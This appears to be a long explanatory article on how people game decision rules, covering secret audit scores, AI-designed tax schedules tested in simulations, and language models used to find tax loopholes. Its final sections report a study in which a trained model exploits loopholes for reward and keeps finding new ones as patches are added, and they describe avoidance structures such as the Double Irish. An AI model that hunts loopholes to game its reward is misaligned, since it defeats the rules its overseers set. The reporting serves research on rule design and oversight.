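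In a simulation with three features and strong gaming, refitting never settled, and its squared error swung between roughly 1,500 and 4,200 in the early rounds. The robust rule's error was 6.9, but paying everyone the average would have given an error of about 10. When nearly every useful feature is easy to fake, a robust rule mostly prevents very large errors.

Estimating costs this way takes months of paid experiments, so the researchers also asked 171 people to guess how Kenyans would respond to each payment. The guesses correlated at 0.30 with the measured costs. According to the study's 2026 online appendix, a rule built on the guesses would have cut the predicted income error under disclosure from $3.88 to $3.64, compared with $3.59 using the measured costs. For intelligence, the guess-based rule made no real difference.

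### Gaming and real improvement

In all of these models, changing a feature counts as faking it. But a pupil who studies for an exam also changes a feature, and the school wants that change. In 2019 the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analysed rules for people who can choose between useful effort and gaming.

Suppose an hour of study adds 3 marks to a pupil's exam and 2 to their homework, while an hour of copying adds 6 to the homework alone. If the school weights exam and homework equally, an hour of study adds 2.5 points to the overall mark and an hour of copying adds 3, so the pupil copies. With 60 percent of the weight on the exam, study adds 2.6 and copying 2.4, so the pupil studies. This small change in weights removes the incentive to copy, and the school doesn't have to catch anyone. If copying raised both marks faster than study, no positive weights would favor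 study, and the school would need a new kind of test.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that if any rule that rewards higher marks can bring out a given kind of effort, a weighted sum can too. *Linear Models are Robust Optimal Under Strategic Behavior* shows something similar for accuracy. For any non-linear rule, some linear rule guarantees the decision maker at least as good a result. Linear contracts can similarly protect an employer who doesn't know what workers might do.

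To choose such weights, a designer has to know whether changing a feature would change the outcome. Buying books may do nothing for a child's reading, even though the number of books predicts it well. A borrower who pays off debt becomes a safer customer, while one who opens an extra account to lift a credit score may not. Data on who repaid can't separate these cases, since both features may predict repayment. John Miller, Smitha Milli and Moritz Hardt argued in 2020 that designing a rule to encourage improvement is a causal inference problem. The designer needs an experiment that changes the feature and measures the outcome. The Kenyan payments were only half of such an experiment. They showed how much people would text for money, but nobody expected more texts to raise anyone's income.

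Designers can also value the same behaviour differently. A firm may be content with a test that everyone crams for, as long as it still ranks the applicants correctly, but a government might take into account the time they wasted cramming.

### Secret scores and random audits

The IRS uses both secrecy and chance. Its discriminant function (DIF) score estimates how much an audit would change the tax due on an individual return, and officials review the high-scoring returns. The IRS keeps the formula confidential, and federal law protects it from disclosure.

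Secrecy works for a time. In Kenya, participants who knew only that the app was looking for high earners seemed to send more texts, although high earners send fewer. But secrets leak, and Björkegren and colleagues cite a study of Colombia, where local officials learned the formula that decided who qualified for social programmes. The resulting manipulation came to 7 percent of the national health and social security budget. Hardt and colleagues note that outsiders can often work out a rule by watching its decisions. A large tax preparation firm sees which of its thousands of clients the IRS audits, while someone who files alone sees only one result. Secrecy may therefore work best against people with the fewest resources.

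Secrecy also makes mistakes hard to challenge, since people who can't see the formula can't show that it treated them wrongly. European data protection law requires organisations to give people meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. The Kenyan result suggests that a rule can be made public with only a modest loss, but it compared only rules with at most three features. The researchers kept the rules short because participants had to understand them, and people in focus groups struggled even with decimals. The 9.3 percent figure therefore leaves out whatever a secret rule might gain from using hundreds of features.

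Another weakness of score-based audits is that they reveal only the kinds of evasion the score was built to detect. If taxpayers invent a scheme that the formula rates as harmless, auditors will rarely see it, and the next version of the formula will rate it as harmless too. The IRS therefore also audits a random sample of returns, whatever their scores, through its National Research Program, and uses the results to update the formula. In the late 2000s the sample was about 13,000 individual returns a year out of roughly 140 million. A one in ten thousand chance of a random audit deters almost nobody, so the program's benefit comes from the data it collects.

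Random audits burden people who aren't suspected of anything. The IRS cancelled a planned round of an earlier, more intrusive programme in 1995 after objections in Congress. But random audits also let outsiders check the secret rules. In 2023 Hadi Elzayn and colleagues estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, although it doesn't record race. Using the random audits, they calculated that choosing returns by the amount of unpaid tax would not have led to higher audit rates for Black taxpayers. The disparity arose partly because the IRS looked for wrongly claimed credits more than for unpaid tax in general.

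A designer can also randomize the decision. Braverman and Garg show that this is sometimes the most efficient choice when the effort of qualified people is counted as a loss. In the school with a bar at 60, suppose a place is worth 10 points of effort and ten pupils start at each score. The roughly 100 pupils between 50 and 60 put in effort worth half a place, on average, to reach the bar. The school could instead publish odds of admission that rise by 10 percentage points for each point scored, from zero at 45 to certainty at 55. Gaining an extra point would then take as much effort as the added chance of admission is worth, so nobody would gain by faking. The school would make about 25 mistakes, half of them rejections of qualified pupils, but pupils would no longer waste effort worth about 50 places.

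Björkegren and colleagues decided against randomizing their rules, because people would then know less about how the app judged them. Publishing the odds partly solves this, but two pupils with a true score of 50 can still get different answers. The school also has to keep to the odds it published. Once nobody fakes, it knows that a pupil who shows 52 is qualified, and it will be tempted to admit every such pupil. If it does, faking starts again the next year. Rejected pupils can't tell whether the draw was fair unless the school holds it in public or lets someone independent inspect it.

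## How have tax policies designed by AI fared against taxpayers who learn?

The Kenyan researchers needed months of paid trials to estimate how people would respond to rules about phone use. A planner could instead simulate an economy of computer programs that learn, let them adapt to a tax, and try millions of taxes on them. The results are useful to the extent that the programs respond as people would. Zheng, Trott and colleagues at the software company Salesforce did this for income tax in *The AI Economist* (2020). They published a revised version with tougher comparisons in 2022, under the same main title. In both versions the planner is also a program that learns.

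### Four workers on a grid

The economy is a grid of 25 by 25 squares with four simulated workers on it. Wood and stone appear on some of the squares. Workers can collect them, trade them for up to ten coins apiece, or use one of each to build a house, which earns the builder between 10 and 30 coins depending on skill. Moving, gathering, trading and building all take effort. Each worker tries to maximize

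u = (C^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) − L

where C is the coins they hold, L is the effort they have spent, and η sets how quickly extra coins lose their value to someone who already has many.

A run lasts ten tax years of 100 steps each. At the start of each year, the planner sets a marginal rate for each of seven brackets. The brackets follow those of the US federal income tax, with one coin standing for $1,000. Each rate can be any multiple of 5 percent, so about 1.8 billion schedules are possible. At the end of the year, workers owe tax on the coins they gained, and the planner divides the revenue equally among them. The planner can see what workers own and earn but, like the government in Mirrlees's model, cannot see how skilled they are.

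Zheng and colleagues gave the planner one of two objectives. The utilitarian objective is a weighted average of the workers' well-being, with more weight on those who have less. The other multiplies total income by a measure of equality, which is 0 if one worker has everything and 1 if all have the same. If three workers have 50 coins each and a fourth has 250, the total is 400 and equality is 0.5, so the score is 200. If a tax leaves them with 60, 60, 60 and 180 coins, the total falls to 360, but equality rises to 0.67 and the score to 240.

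Workers and planner both use reinforcement learning, which means trying actions and gradually favouring those that led to a higher reward. Training them together is unstable, much as yearly tax revisions can be. When the tax schedule changes, some of the workers' habits become unprofitable, and as the workers adapt, the schedule becomes outdated. Untrained workers are also a poor guide for setting taxes, because they wander around, spend effort, rarely earn a coin, and soon learn to do nothing.

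The researchers therefore introduced the difficulties one at a time. For the first 50 million steps there was no tax, and the penalty for effort started low and rose. Then taxes began, and training continued for another billion steps, or ten million tax years. A cap on the highest rate rose gradually (from 10 to 100 percent in the 2020 version). At first the planner chose its rates largely at random, so that workers learned to respond to a wide range of schedules before it began to optimize. When the planner began optimizing too soon, it failed to improve.

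Workers see the current tax rates and have already learned how to respond to many different ones, so when the planner tries a schedule, the incomes it observes include their reaction. Refitting a tax to last year's returns would miss that reaction. The planner can therefore look for the performatively optimal schedule, the best one after people have responded, rather than one that is only stable.

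### The gain over Saez's formula

Zheng and colleagues first tested the method in a simpler economy where theory already gives the answer. In it, 100 workers each choose their hours once and never trade. Well-being is after-tax income minus c·l^δ, where l is hours worked and c and δ are constants. Everyone's income then has an elasticity of about 1/(δ − 1) at every tax rate, which is close to the case Saez's formula was made for. The AI planner's tax schedule was nearly the same as the formula's, and welfare did not differ significantly.

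On the grid the AI planner did better than the formula:

| Economy | Gain in utilitarian welfare | Gain in equality times productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Four workers | 8% | 12% |
| Ten workers | 2% | 8.6% |

It also outperformed a simplified US federal schedule and an economy with no tax. The 2020 version reported a larger gain over the formula, 16 percent in equality times productivity. For that version, the researchers estimated the formula's elasticity from the workers' incomes. In 2022 they used whichever elasticity worked best for the formula, which may be why the lead shrank.

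With four workers, the AI planner produced an odd schedule, with its highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and its lowest in the brackets on either side. The formula's rates mostly fell as income rose, because incomes on the grid have a ceiling instead of the long upper tail found in real countries. The old result that the highest earner should face a marginal rate of zero applies to a quarter of the population on this grid but to almost nobody in the United States. Neither schedule is a guide to American tax rates, and Zheng and colleagues warn against applying their results to real policy.

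Part of the AI planner's advantage came from trade, which the formula ignores. The most skilled worker learns to buy wood and stone and build houses, while the others gather materials to sell. When the tax rate on incomes from 204 to 510 coins rises, the builder buys less and the price of materials drops, so the two least skilled workers earn less even though they never reach that bracket. This is a small version of the surgeon and nurse problem. A planner that tries schedules on the whole economy accounts for such effects without needing an explicit model of them. Under the AI planner's schedule, the low-skilled workers earned 9 percent more from trading than under the alternatives.

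In the same comparison, Zheng and colleagues found that the usual estimate of the elasticity was far below the value that worked best in Saez's formula. They made the estimate by imposing a range of flat taxes on the four-worker economy and regressing total income on the share that workers kept, which gave 0.87. They then tried many values in the formula, trained the workers afresh under each resulting schedule, and found that welfare was highest with an elasticity of about 3. With the American value of a, 1.5, the top-rate formula would give a rate of 43 percent for an elasticity of 0.87 and 18 percent for an elasticity of 3.

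The elasticity of 3 is the value at which the formula performs best in an economy that breaks its assumptions, not a measurement of anyone's behaviour. Zheng and colleagues attribute the gap between it and the regression's estimate of 0.87 mainly to interactions between workers. The flat taxes behind that estimate may also have contributed. Workers gain nothing by moving income from one year to another under a flat tax, but they do under the formula's own schedule, so the regression could not pick up a response that the schedule would then create. Kopczuk's point that a government partly chooses the elasticity when it writes its tax code applies here. A real government would have had only the 0.87 estimate and would have set its rates too high.

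### High years and low years

The simulated workers learned on their own to avoid tax by alternating between high and low incomes. Postponing income is easy in the grid world, since wood and stone are not taxable until a worker sells them or builds with them.

Under a simplified schedule that taxes the first 100 coins at 40 percent and anything above that at 20 percent, a worker who earns 100 coins every year pays 80 coins over two years. One who earns nothing in the first year and 200 in the second pays only 60, because half the income is taxed at the lower rate. If the two rates are swapped, the steady worker pays 40 coins and the alternating worker pays 60. The US schedule is progressive, meaning its rates rise with income, so alternating increases the tax owed. That is why the workers never alternated under the US rates but did under both the formula's schedule and the AI planner's, which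 have lower rates on some high incomes.

The AI planner could have ended the practice by choosing a progressive schedule, but it chose one that allowed it. The planner lost more revenue the more the workers alternated, but it still collected more than any of the alternatives. That is reasonable if the objective is right, because the best rule for people who respond to it may well be one that some of them game.

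High earners moved income in 1992 and 2009 because they knew that a different tax rate was coming. Workers on the grid see only the current year's rates, so they can exploit the shape of a schedule but get no advance notice of a new one.

### Does the method escape the Lucas critique?

Zheng and colleagues state that their framework "does not suffer from the Lucas critique", because its workers are designed to adapt to policy. This is correct within the grid. Lucas objected to models whose parameters summarize habits people formed under an old policy, whereas these workers learn new habits for each kind of schedule. Their alternating incomes show that these habits can include moves the researchers had not written down.

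But the researchers still fixed the workers' preferences, skills and effort costs, which they tuned so that incomes under the US rates roughly matched American incomes in 2018. They also limited workers to 50 actions: moving in four directions, placing 44 kinds of order to buy or sell, building a house, and doing nothing. Workers cannot hide income, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, and they can't call their earnings something else, set up a company, or leave the grid. Of the responses in Slemrod's hierarchy, workers can retime income and change their work, but they can't rename income.

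Suppose the simulation had one more action, which turned taxable coins into untaxed ones at a cost of a fifth of their value. Workers trained with this action would use it whenever their marginal rate was above 20 percent, and the planner would learn to allow for it. A planner trained without it would keep setting higher rates, and the problem would appear only once real taxpayers found the action. The claim about the Lucas critique therefore holds only for the simulation's 50 actions. The taxpayer responses that surprised governments, such as the move to S corporations after 1986 or the Double Irish, mostly involved actions that nobody had listed in advance.

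Researchers can add more kinds of taxpayer response to their simulations. In 2025, for example, Teddy Lazebnik and Labib Shami used a language model and reinforcement learning to simulate how tax evasion emerges in a population. But each addition covers a kind of response that somebody has already thought of.

### Are the simulated taxpayers any good?

Even with a complete list of actions, a simulation will mislead the planner if its taxpayers are slow to find the best actions. Curry, Trott and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Solutions in Large Economic Networks using Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested for this in an economy of 100 workers and 10 firms. They found that it was difficult for any type of participant to do better by changing its behaviour while the others kept theirs. The planner's income and corporate taxes raised welfare 15 percent above the alternatives. The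 check is useful, but it finds only the improvements that a learning program can discover among the available actions.

Results from *TaxAI* (Mi, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a larger simulator, suggest that outcomes depend heavily on how taxpayers learn. The paper ran seven learning methods on the same economy of 100 households, with maximizing social welfare as the goal each time. The highest output per person was about seventeen times the lowest, and the highest welfare score was more than three times the lowest. At most one of the seven methods can have found the best policy with households responding as well as they could, and a government that had run only one would have had no way of knowing how far off it was.

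Real people's preferences may also differ from those of the simulated workers. In 2021 Eric Zhao, Stephan Zheng and two colleagues proposed a remedy called ERMAS (epsilon-robust multi-agent simulation). The planner trains against workers whose behaviour can fall short of what is best for them by up to a small amount ε, in whichever way hurts the planner most. A person whose preferences differ a little from the assumed ones would look like such a worker. When the researchers changed how much workers on the AI Economist's grid disliked risk, the ERMAS taxes produced up to 15 percent more welfare than taxes from ordinary training. Like worst-case planning in performative prediction, ERMAS protects against misjudging how people respond. It doesn't give the simulated workers any new actions, since a worker who is more afraid of risk still has the same 50.

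### Bigger populations, fewer choices

Later simulations have many more taxpayers, and several use large language models in place of reinforcement learning. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *TaxAgent*, and Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, both had a language model play each taxpayer and another play the planner. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game*, returned to reinforcement learning and added competition between governments. The choices open to a taxpayer became fewer:

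| Simulation | Taxpayers | What each one chooses |
|---|---|---|
| AI Economist, Zheng and colleagues | 4 or 10 | where to move, what to gather, trade and build |
| TaxAI, Mi and colleagues | up to 10,000 | hours of work, share of money saved |
| TaxAgent, Wang and colleagues | 50 | how much to work and consume |
| LLM Economist, Karten and colleagues | 100 | weekly hours of work |
| Multi-group tax game, Guo and colleagues | households under several governments | hours of work, share of money saved |

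Mi and colleagues report that TaxAI's households show "tax evasion behavior". Households trained with one of the seven methods paid less tax and had higher well-being than households that chose at random or followed a policy from an older search technique. But they lowered their tax by working and spending less, and the simulator gives them no way to conceal anything. Economists would call that a real response, the kind that the Mirrlees model already includes. A government that reads the term "tax evasion" could wrongly conclude that the policy had been tested against evasion.

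The simulations also give conflicting results about the effects of taxes. In the AI Economist, total income is highest without tax. In TaxAgent, the economy without tax had the lowest productivity and more than 10 percent unemployment. In TaxAI's welfare test, the untaxed economy broke down after one year, while others lasted up to 300. Real economies may well need some taxation and public spending to work, but these results come from how the researchers set up wages, prices and government debt. Wang and colleagues found that their AI planner balanced equality and productivity better than Saez's formula or the US rates, though only after about 40 simulated months. That finding also depends on how they set up the simulation.

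Guo and colleagues do let the tax base leave. Several governments tax capital, and each period the capital that flows out of a country is

φ × (its rate − the average rate) × its capital

If φ is 0.5, a country whose tax rate is 10 percentage points above the average loses 5 percent of its capital. The planners lowered income inequality by 5.0 percent and raised output by 4.1 percent compared with an ordinary learning method. The simulation includes tax competition, which the earlier ones lack. But a formula moves the capital, so no household or company can look for a lower-tax route. Because the formula is smooth, it also leaves out abrupt moves by a few very large companies, like those that followed the closure of the Double Irish.

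### The LLM Economist

Karten and colleagues gave each of their 100 workers a short biography, with an occupation, an age and views on taxes, and drew their skills from a distribution that matches US census data. One worker was a 32-year-old entrepreneur who felt higher taxes punish success. A language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, chose how many hours each worker would work a week, from 0 to 100, based on the biography and the worker's recent pay and taxes. The same model, with different instructions, acted as the planner. Once a tax year it received a summary of incomes and well-being and the best tax schedule so far, and could raise or lower each of the seven US tax rates by up to 20 percentage points.

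The length of the tax year made a large difference. When the planner revised the schedule every 8 steps, it reached 62 percent of the highest welfare the researchers had found. With 128 steps it reached 90 percent, and a longer year brought no further gain. The workers needed about 120 steps to settle after a change, so with shorter years the planner evaluated each schedule before they had finished adapting to it. Real taxpayers take far longer to settle, as Browne and Phillips found with Britain's 50 percent rate.

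The AI planner's schedule raised welfare by 93 percent over the current US rates, while a schedule that Karten and colleagues label "Saez" raised it by 114 percent. The label is loose, because with seven brackets the researchers could not estimate a single elasticity for the Saez formula. They instead tried variations on the AI planner's own schedule and kept the best one. Welfare under the planner's schedule was therefore about a tenth lower than under a better schedule close by. In a simpler version with three brackets, where the researchers could use the formula properly, it also did better than the AI planner. Karten and colleagues write in the abstract that their planner improves on Saez solutions, but it did worse in both of these comparisons.

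Much of the 93 percent gain may come from satisfying simulated workers, whose opinions the language model wrote. In this version, workers also judge whether the tax satisfies them, and lose well-being if it doesn't. A schedule that is wrong for a worker in one bracket cuts their well-being by half, so a worker who becomes satisfied could double their well-being while working the same hours for the same pay.

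Stronger models did better. With GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, the simulation reached 98 percent of the highest welfare instead of 90 percent. GPT-4o ran the workers as well as the planner, but the workers still chose only their hours, from 0 to 100, so a more capable model could only make them better at that choice.

In one variant, the workers could also vote each year to keep the planner or replace it with a rival who had published a platform. In a society of three, two workers kept electing each other, and the third ended up about 25 percent worse off. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare rose and fell with the turnover. Karten and colleagues suggest that elections lessen the problem Lucas described, because the rules can change along with the economy. Elections do give people a new way to respond to a bad tax, but a planner that is replaced every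 year has less time to see how people respond to its schedule, and voting doesn't reveal the responses that are missing from the model.

### Playing against people

In 2020 Zheng and colleagues tested one of their AI-designed schedules on people. They recruited Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to play a version of the grid game in groups of four. Each group played under four tax schedules in random order. Each game lasted five minutes, and participants earned $5 plus a performance bonus of up to $10.

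The AI schedule matched Saez's formula on equality times productivity, and beat it and the other alternatives on welfare weighted towards the poorest. The researchers had not retrained it for people, but they shrank the income brackets to a third of their size because people earned less than the programs. They also switched off trading because participants found it too hard to use. Trade was a large part of what the formula had missed, so its absence may explain why the AI schedule no longer led on equality times productivity.

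The results come from about 110 games. The researchers excluded another 14 in which total income was below 1,000 coins, citing lost connections and idle players, among other problems. A bad tax would also lower income, so excluding these games could hide a bad result. The screen also told players how many more houses were worth building, which left them less to work out.

Some people blocked others from reaching wood and stone or trapped them in corners. The simulated workers could have done this too but had learned not to, so the planner was never trained against such behavior.

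Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, involved people in the design from the start. They ran a game at the AI company DeepMind with four players and ten rounds. In each round, every player receives some coins and decides how many to put in a common fund. The fund grows by 60 percent, and a rule divides it among the players. One player receives 10 coins a round, and the other three all receive the same amount, which is 10 or less.

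It is difficult to keep the richest player contributing. Suppose that player receives 10 coins, the other three receive 2 each, and the rule pays people according to the share of their coins that they put in. If everyone contributes everything, the 16 coins become 25.6, and each player gets 6.4. The richest player would do better by keeping all 10, but then the fund would be only 9.6 coins and the others would get 3.2 each. Under this rule, which Koster and colleagues call liberal egalitarian, the richest players did contribute less when the others were poorer.

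The researchers recorded people playing, then trained neural networks to imitate how they contributed and voted. They used reinforcement learning to find the rule that would win the most votes from these simulated players, tried it on new people, added the new data and repeated the process. In the final test, each group played under two rules and then voted on which to use for one more paid round. The AI's rule won 66.2 percent of votes against equal division, 60.8 percent against a rule that paid people in proportion to what they put in, and 54.5 percent against the liberal egalitarian rule. In the most unequal games, however, it got 47.4 percent against the liberal egalitarian rule.

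The AI's rule also pays people according to the share of their coins that they contribute, but gives almost nothing to anyone who puts in less than about half. People seem to like a rule that punishes free riders. Koster and colleagues also trained 61 experienced players for about an hour, then paid them £2 a vote to divide the money. In a new group of players, 63.3 percent preferred the AI's rule to these human referees.

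For tax design, the most important comparison was with a second AI rule, trained in the same way except that the simulated players maximized their own winnings instead of imitating people. Zheng and colleagues also trained their workers to maximize their own gains. The second rule paid out mainly to the three poorer players. When real people played, the rich players soon stopped contributing and everyone ended up with less. Of the participants, 57.2 percent preferred the rule trained on imitations. The two rules did about equally well when all players started with the same amount, so the assumption of perfect self-interest failed only when there was inequality to correct, which is when a tax planner would need it.

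Using networks that imitate people gave a better rule than using players who work out their best response to each new rule. The Lucas critique favors the second method, because imitations store habits from past rules. The repeated rounds of new data probably helped the networks by showing them how people behaved under rules close to the final one. A government could not easily collect such data for a tax it had never tried. Participants in the game also had only one decision to make, how many coins to contribute, and the researchers saw every coin.

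In a 2025 follow-up, Koster and colleagues applied the approach to a shared resource that runs out if too few people give something back. The AI planner gave people more when the resource was plentiful, and temporarily gave less to those who had kept everything. The researchers studied its behavior and wrote a simpler rule that they could explain to the players, who preferred it to the planner's.

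## What changes when taxpayers can use AI to search for loopholes?

The workers in the AI Economist could not set up a company because the simulation did not include that action. Real taxpayers find new actions by reading the law or by paying someone who has read it. This is expensive because US tax law runs to hundreds of thousands of pages of statutes, court decisions and official guidance, and many specialists charge more than $1,000 an hour. Since 2025, researchers have tested whether programs can do some of this work. If they can, taxpayers will optimize their responses to the tax a planner has optimized.

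### A search through coded laws

Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?*, built a program that searches for ways to organize a multinational company. They translated a dozen legal provisions into Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of logical rules. The provisions included American, European and Bermudan rules for setting up companies, an EU directive on royalties, and the American check-the-box rule.

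The search starts with one American company that owns a patent. At each step the program can add a subsidiary, license the patent to another company, or transfer it once, if the coded laws allow it. A company that holds or licenses the patent earns a fixed revenue in its country: $700 million in the United States, $300 million in Germany, $100 million in the Netherlands and $30 million in Ireland. Bermuda has no customers. A licensor can charge 90 percent of the licensee's revenue, and a company that qualifies for several tax reductions takes the largest. The program scores each structure by its after-tax profit minus its setup cost.

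Fratrič and colleagues then kept only the structures that did business in all four countries. Since these earn the same revenue from the same customers, their profits after tax should be almost equal if the law treats them alike. Instead, they fell into groups separated by steep drops in profit. The most profitable group used two provisions of Dutch tax law about 2.9 times each, versus 0.1 to 0.6 times in the other groups, a pattern that pointed to the Dutch Sandwich.

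The Double Irish did not stand out clearly in the counts, so the researchers used a second program to learn which links between companies set the profitable structures apart. In the ten strongest links, an Irish company managed from Bermuda licensed the patent to a Dutch company, which licensed it to the rest of the group. Of the structures that matched the rules it learned, 83 percent were in the highly profitable category, and these made up about two-thirds of that category.

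The researchers had coded only the parts of the scheme, and the search put them together. This goes beyond the tax simulations, where workers could combine actions but none of the actions involved the law. However, Fratrič and colleagues chose the dozen provisions knowing that they allowed this scheme. Finding an unknown scheme in the whole tax code is much harder. The second program also learned from structures that the researchers had labelled as avoidance because the structures' profits were above a threshold. A government can't label real companies this way, because it doesn't see all the income they shelter.

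Fratrič and colleagues regard translating laws into code as the main bottleneck. They asked language models to translate a tax reduction for holding companies that are based in Ireland but not managed from there, and even the larger models were not reliable enough. Models write code much better now than they did in early 2025, so this obstacle has probably shrunk. But someone still has to decide what an ambiguous provision means before anyone can code it.

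### Treating the law as software

Computer scientists have long had tools for finding flaws in rules that a computer can read. A theorem prover looks for a proof that a statement follows from a set of rules. A model checker searches the situations that the rules allow for one that breaks a stated requirement. Microsoft used a model checker to find errors in the device drivers that made Windows crash. In *Posting Through the Singularity* (2026), the legal philosopher Scott Shapiro argues that such tools can find legal loopholes before lawyers do, because they apply rules more strictly than the people who wrote them.

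The two definitions of residence behind the Double Irish, by place of incorporation in the United States and by place of management in Ireland, show how this would work. A legislator might require that every company connected only with these two countries be resident in at least one of them. A model checker would try the four possible cases:

| Incorporated in | Managed from | Resident in the US? | Resident in Ireland? |
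|---|---|---|---|
| United States | United States | yes | no |
| United States | Ireland | yes | yes |
| Ireland | Ireland | no | yes |
| Ireland | United States | no | no |

The last row breaks the requirement, so the checker would report it. Each country's rule makes sense by itself, and the gap appears only when someone reads them together. American companies had already found this gap. A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2013 that Apple had Irish subsidiaries that were run from the United States and claimed to be tax resident nowhere.

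Four cases are easy to check by hand, but the number grows quickly. If a company can be incorporated in any of five countries and managed from any of the five, there are 25 kinds of company. A group of four companies can then be set up in 390,625 ways, not counting any licences.

Researchers have been writing law as code for decades. In the 1970s L. Thorne McCarty built Taxman, a program that reasoned about the taxation of corporate reorganizations, and in 1986 Marek Sergot and colleagues turned the British Nationality Act into a logic program. In 2021 Denis Merigoux and colleagues published Catala, a programming language that follows the way statutes are written, with a general rule first and then its exceptions. This order lets lawyers check the code against the text. While using Catala to code the French family benefits rules, they found an error in the government's calculator.

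This work shows that translating a law into code can expose mistakes, but translating even a few sections takes a lot of expert time. The harder problem is that tax law deliberately uses terms with no exact definition. A model checker can test whether a company's directors meet in Bermuda, but it can test whether a transaction has a substantial non-tax purpose only after someone replaces that standard with a precise rule, which may have loopholes that the standard doesn't. Reading the law literally also produces false alarms, because courts would reject many of the loopholes found this way.

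### Thirty-six known tax shelters

Language models can read legal text directly, without a translation into code. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested them on Shelter Check, a collection of 36 American tax strategies. Of these, 29 came from the IRS's list of abusive transactions, and the others came from court cases, flaws in the 2017 tax act and an IRS news release. The public descriptions leave out details that a taxpayer would need, so a tax lawyer spent at least nine hours reconstructing each strategy step by step. Each entry includes the relevant legal texts, the taxpayer's situation and goals, the steps, a legal analysis, and one sabotaged step that makes the strategy fail.

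The researchers asked each model two questions about every strategy. One was whether it was viable, meaning that there was a reasonable legal argument for it. The other was whether it was correct, meaning that it would hold up in court. The difference matters in practice, because an American taxpayer who discloses a strategy with a reasonable basis can often avoid penalties even if it later fails. These are the results when the models did not see the lawyer's analysis:

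| Model | Real strategies called viable | Real strategies called correct | Sabotaged strategies called viable |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 35 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 12 of 36 |
| Claude 4 (Anthropic) | 35 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 20 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 (Google) | 34 of 36 | 31 of 36 | 14 of 36 |
| Llama 3.3 (Meta) | 36 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 31 of 36 |

An expert would have rejected every sabotaged strategy, but o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 called a third or more of them viable. The models accepted even more in an earlier version of the test, often by assuming facts that nobody had given them. Blair-Stanek and colleagues therefore rewrote the sabotaged steps until these three models no longer called any of those steps correct.

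This weakness limits how useful a model is as a filter. Suppose a program proposes 1,000 strategies and 300 of them work. If a second model makes errors at o3's rates, it passes 292 of the working strategies and 233 of the broken ones, so a little over half of what it passes is sound. If only 10 of the 1,000 work, a lawyer would have to read about 340 strategies to find them, instead of all 1,000.

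The researchers also asked two older models, o1-preview and Claude 3.5, to invent complete strategies from the legal texts, the taxpayer's situation and the goals. The tax expert judged that 11 of o1-preview's 36 strategies and 7 of Claude 3.5's would work. When the newer models graded these strategies, their grades correlated only weakly with the expert's (0.30 to 0.48). Claude 4 graded half of the strategies higher than the expert did.

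One of the successful strategies from o1-preview, a model released in 2024, appears to be new. It combines familiar legal devices so that a taxpayer keeps most of a loss while other people report most of the matching gain. Blair-Stanek and colleagues searched court decisions and IRS documents and found no earlier record of it, though a tax adviser could have used it privately. An expert thought the strategy would work, but no court has ruled on it.

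Stronger models now exist, so these scores are more useful for seeing which tasks are difficult than for judging what is possible now. In 2025 the models were better at proposing strategies than at recognizing which ones would fail. A tax authority needs both skills, but an adviser with a few promising ideas can check them by hand.

Blair-Stanek and colleagues write that tax-minimization schemes cost the US government over $600 billion a year. But the IRS estimate they cite covers the whole tax gap, which includes unreported cash income and bills that people don't pay. Better loophole detection could recover only part of that amount.

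### Loopholes found through training

In these studies, people told the models to look for tax strategies. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, asked whether a model would find loopholes if it was only rewarded for good results. They built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems. Thirty-two are based on real rules that officials later tightened, including rules on corporate profit shifting, insider trading, drug patents and airline tickets. They removed the fixes and kept them as an answer key. Another 20 contain invented loopholes, and the last 20 move those loopholes to fictional worlds.

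In each round of training, the model reads the rules and the scoring system, then writes several plans. A second language model, Gemini 3 Flash, identifies which actions from a fixed list each plan uses, applies their effects and calculates a score. Plans that beat the previous best score earn the largest rewards. When a plan succeeds through a loophole, the program writes a patch banning that loophole and adds the patch to the rules for the next round. Plans that break a patch earn no reward.

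The trained model was Qwen3-30B, a fairly small open model from 2025. For the 32 real rule systems, its plans covered 61 percent of the fixes that officials had made, compared with 46 to 52 percent for four other small models. Ninety-one percent of its plans exploited a loophole that one of those fixes had closed.

Training explains only part of this. The same model without that training, asked to write the same number of plans in one batch, covered 54 percent of the fixes with a precision of 84 percent. In the fictional worlds it covered 61 percent, against 52 percent for the model trained there. Training on the real rules seemed to teach a more general skill, since a model trained that way did better in the fictional worlds than one trained in them. The historical loopholes were also public knowledge, so some of them may have been in the model's original training data. That would help explain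 why its patches for drug patents began with reforms from 2003 and 2013, in that order, and continued with proposals that Congress has not enacted.

### Why penalties and patches did not end the search

Liu and colleagues multiplied every penalty in the scoring system by factors from 0 to 20. Larger penalties delayed the first successful loophole, but the share of historical fixes that the model rediscovered stayed about the same. A penalty applies only to a listed outcome, such as a platform suspending an account, and a good loophole avoids that outcome.

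For example, suppose one plan earns 100 points but carries a 50 percent risk of a 10-point fine, while another earns 90 points and breaks no rule. The first plan is worth 95 points on average, so the search picks it. If the fine is 20 times larger, the first plan is worth nothing on average, so the search picks the second, which complies with the letter of the rules. Tougher penalties for tax evasion can likewise make legal avoidance more attractive.

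In five of the real rule systems, Liu and colleagues ran the process for 100 rounds instead of 10, and new loopholes kept appearing throughout. Under the airline ticket rules, the model found 65 loopholes, and the program wrote 54 patches. Many patches banned only the particular form an exploit had taken and left the underlying mechanism in place. A tax version would be a series of rules, with one against paying royalties to Bermuda, another against paying them to the Cayman Islands, and so on. A global minimum tax would avoid this problem.

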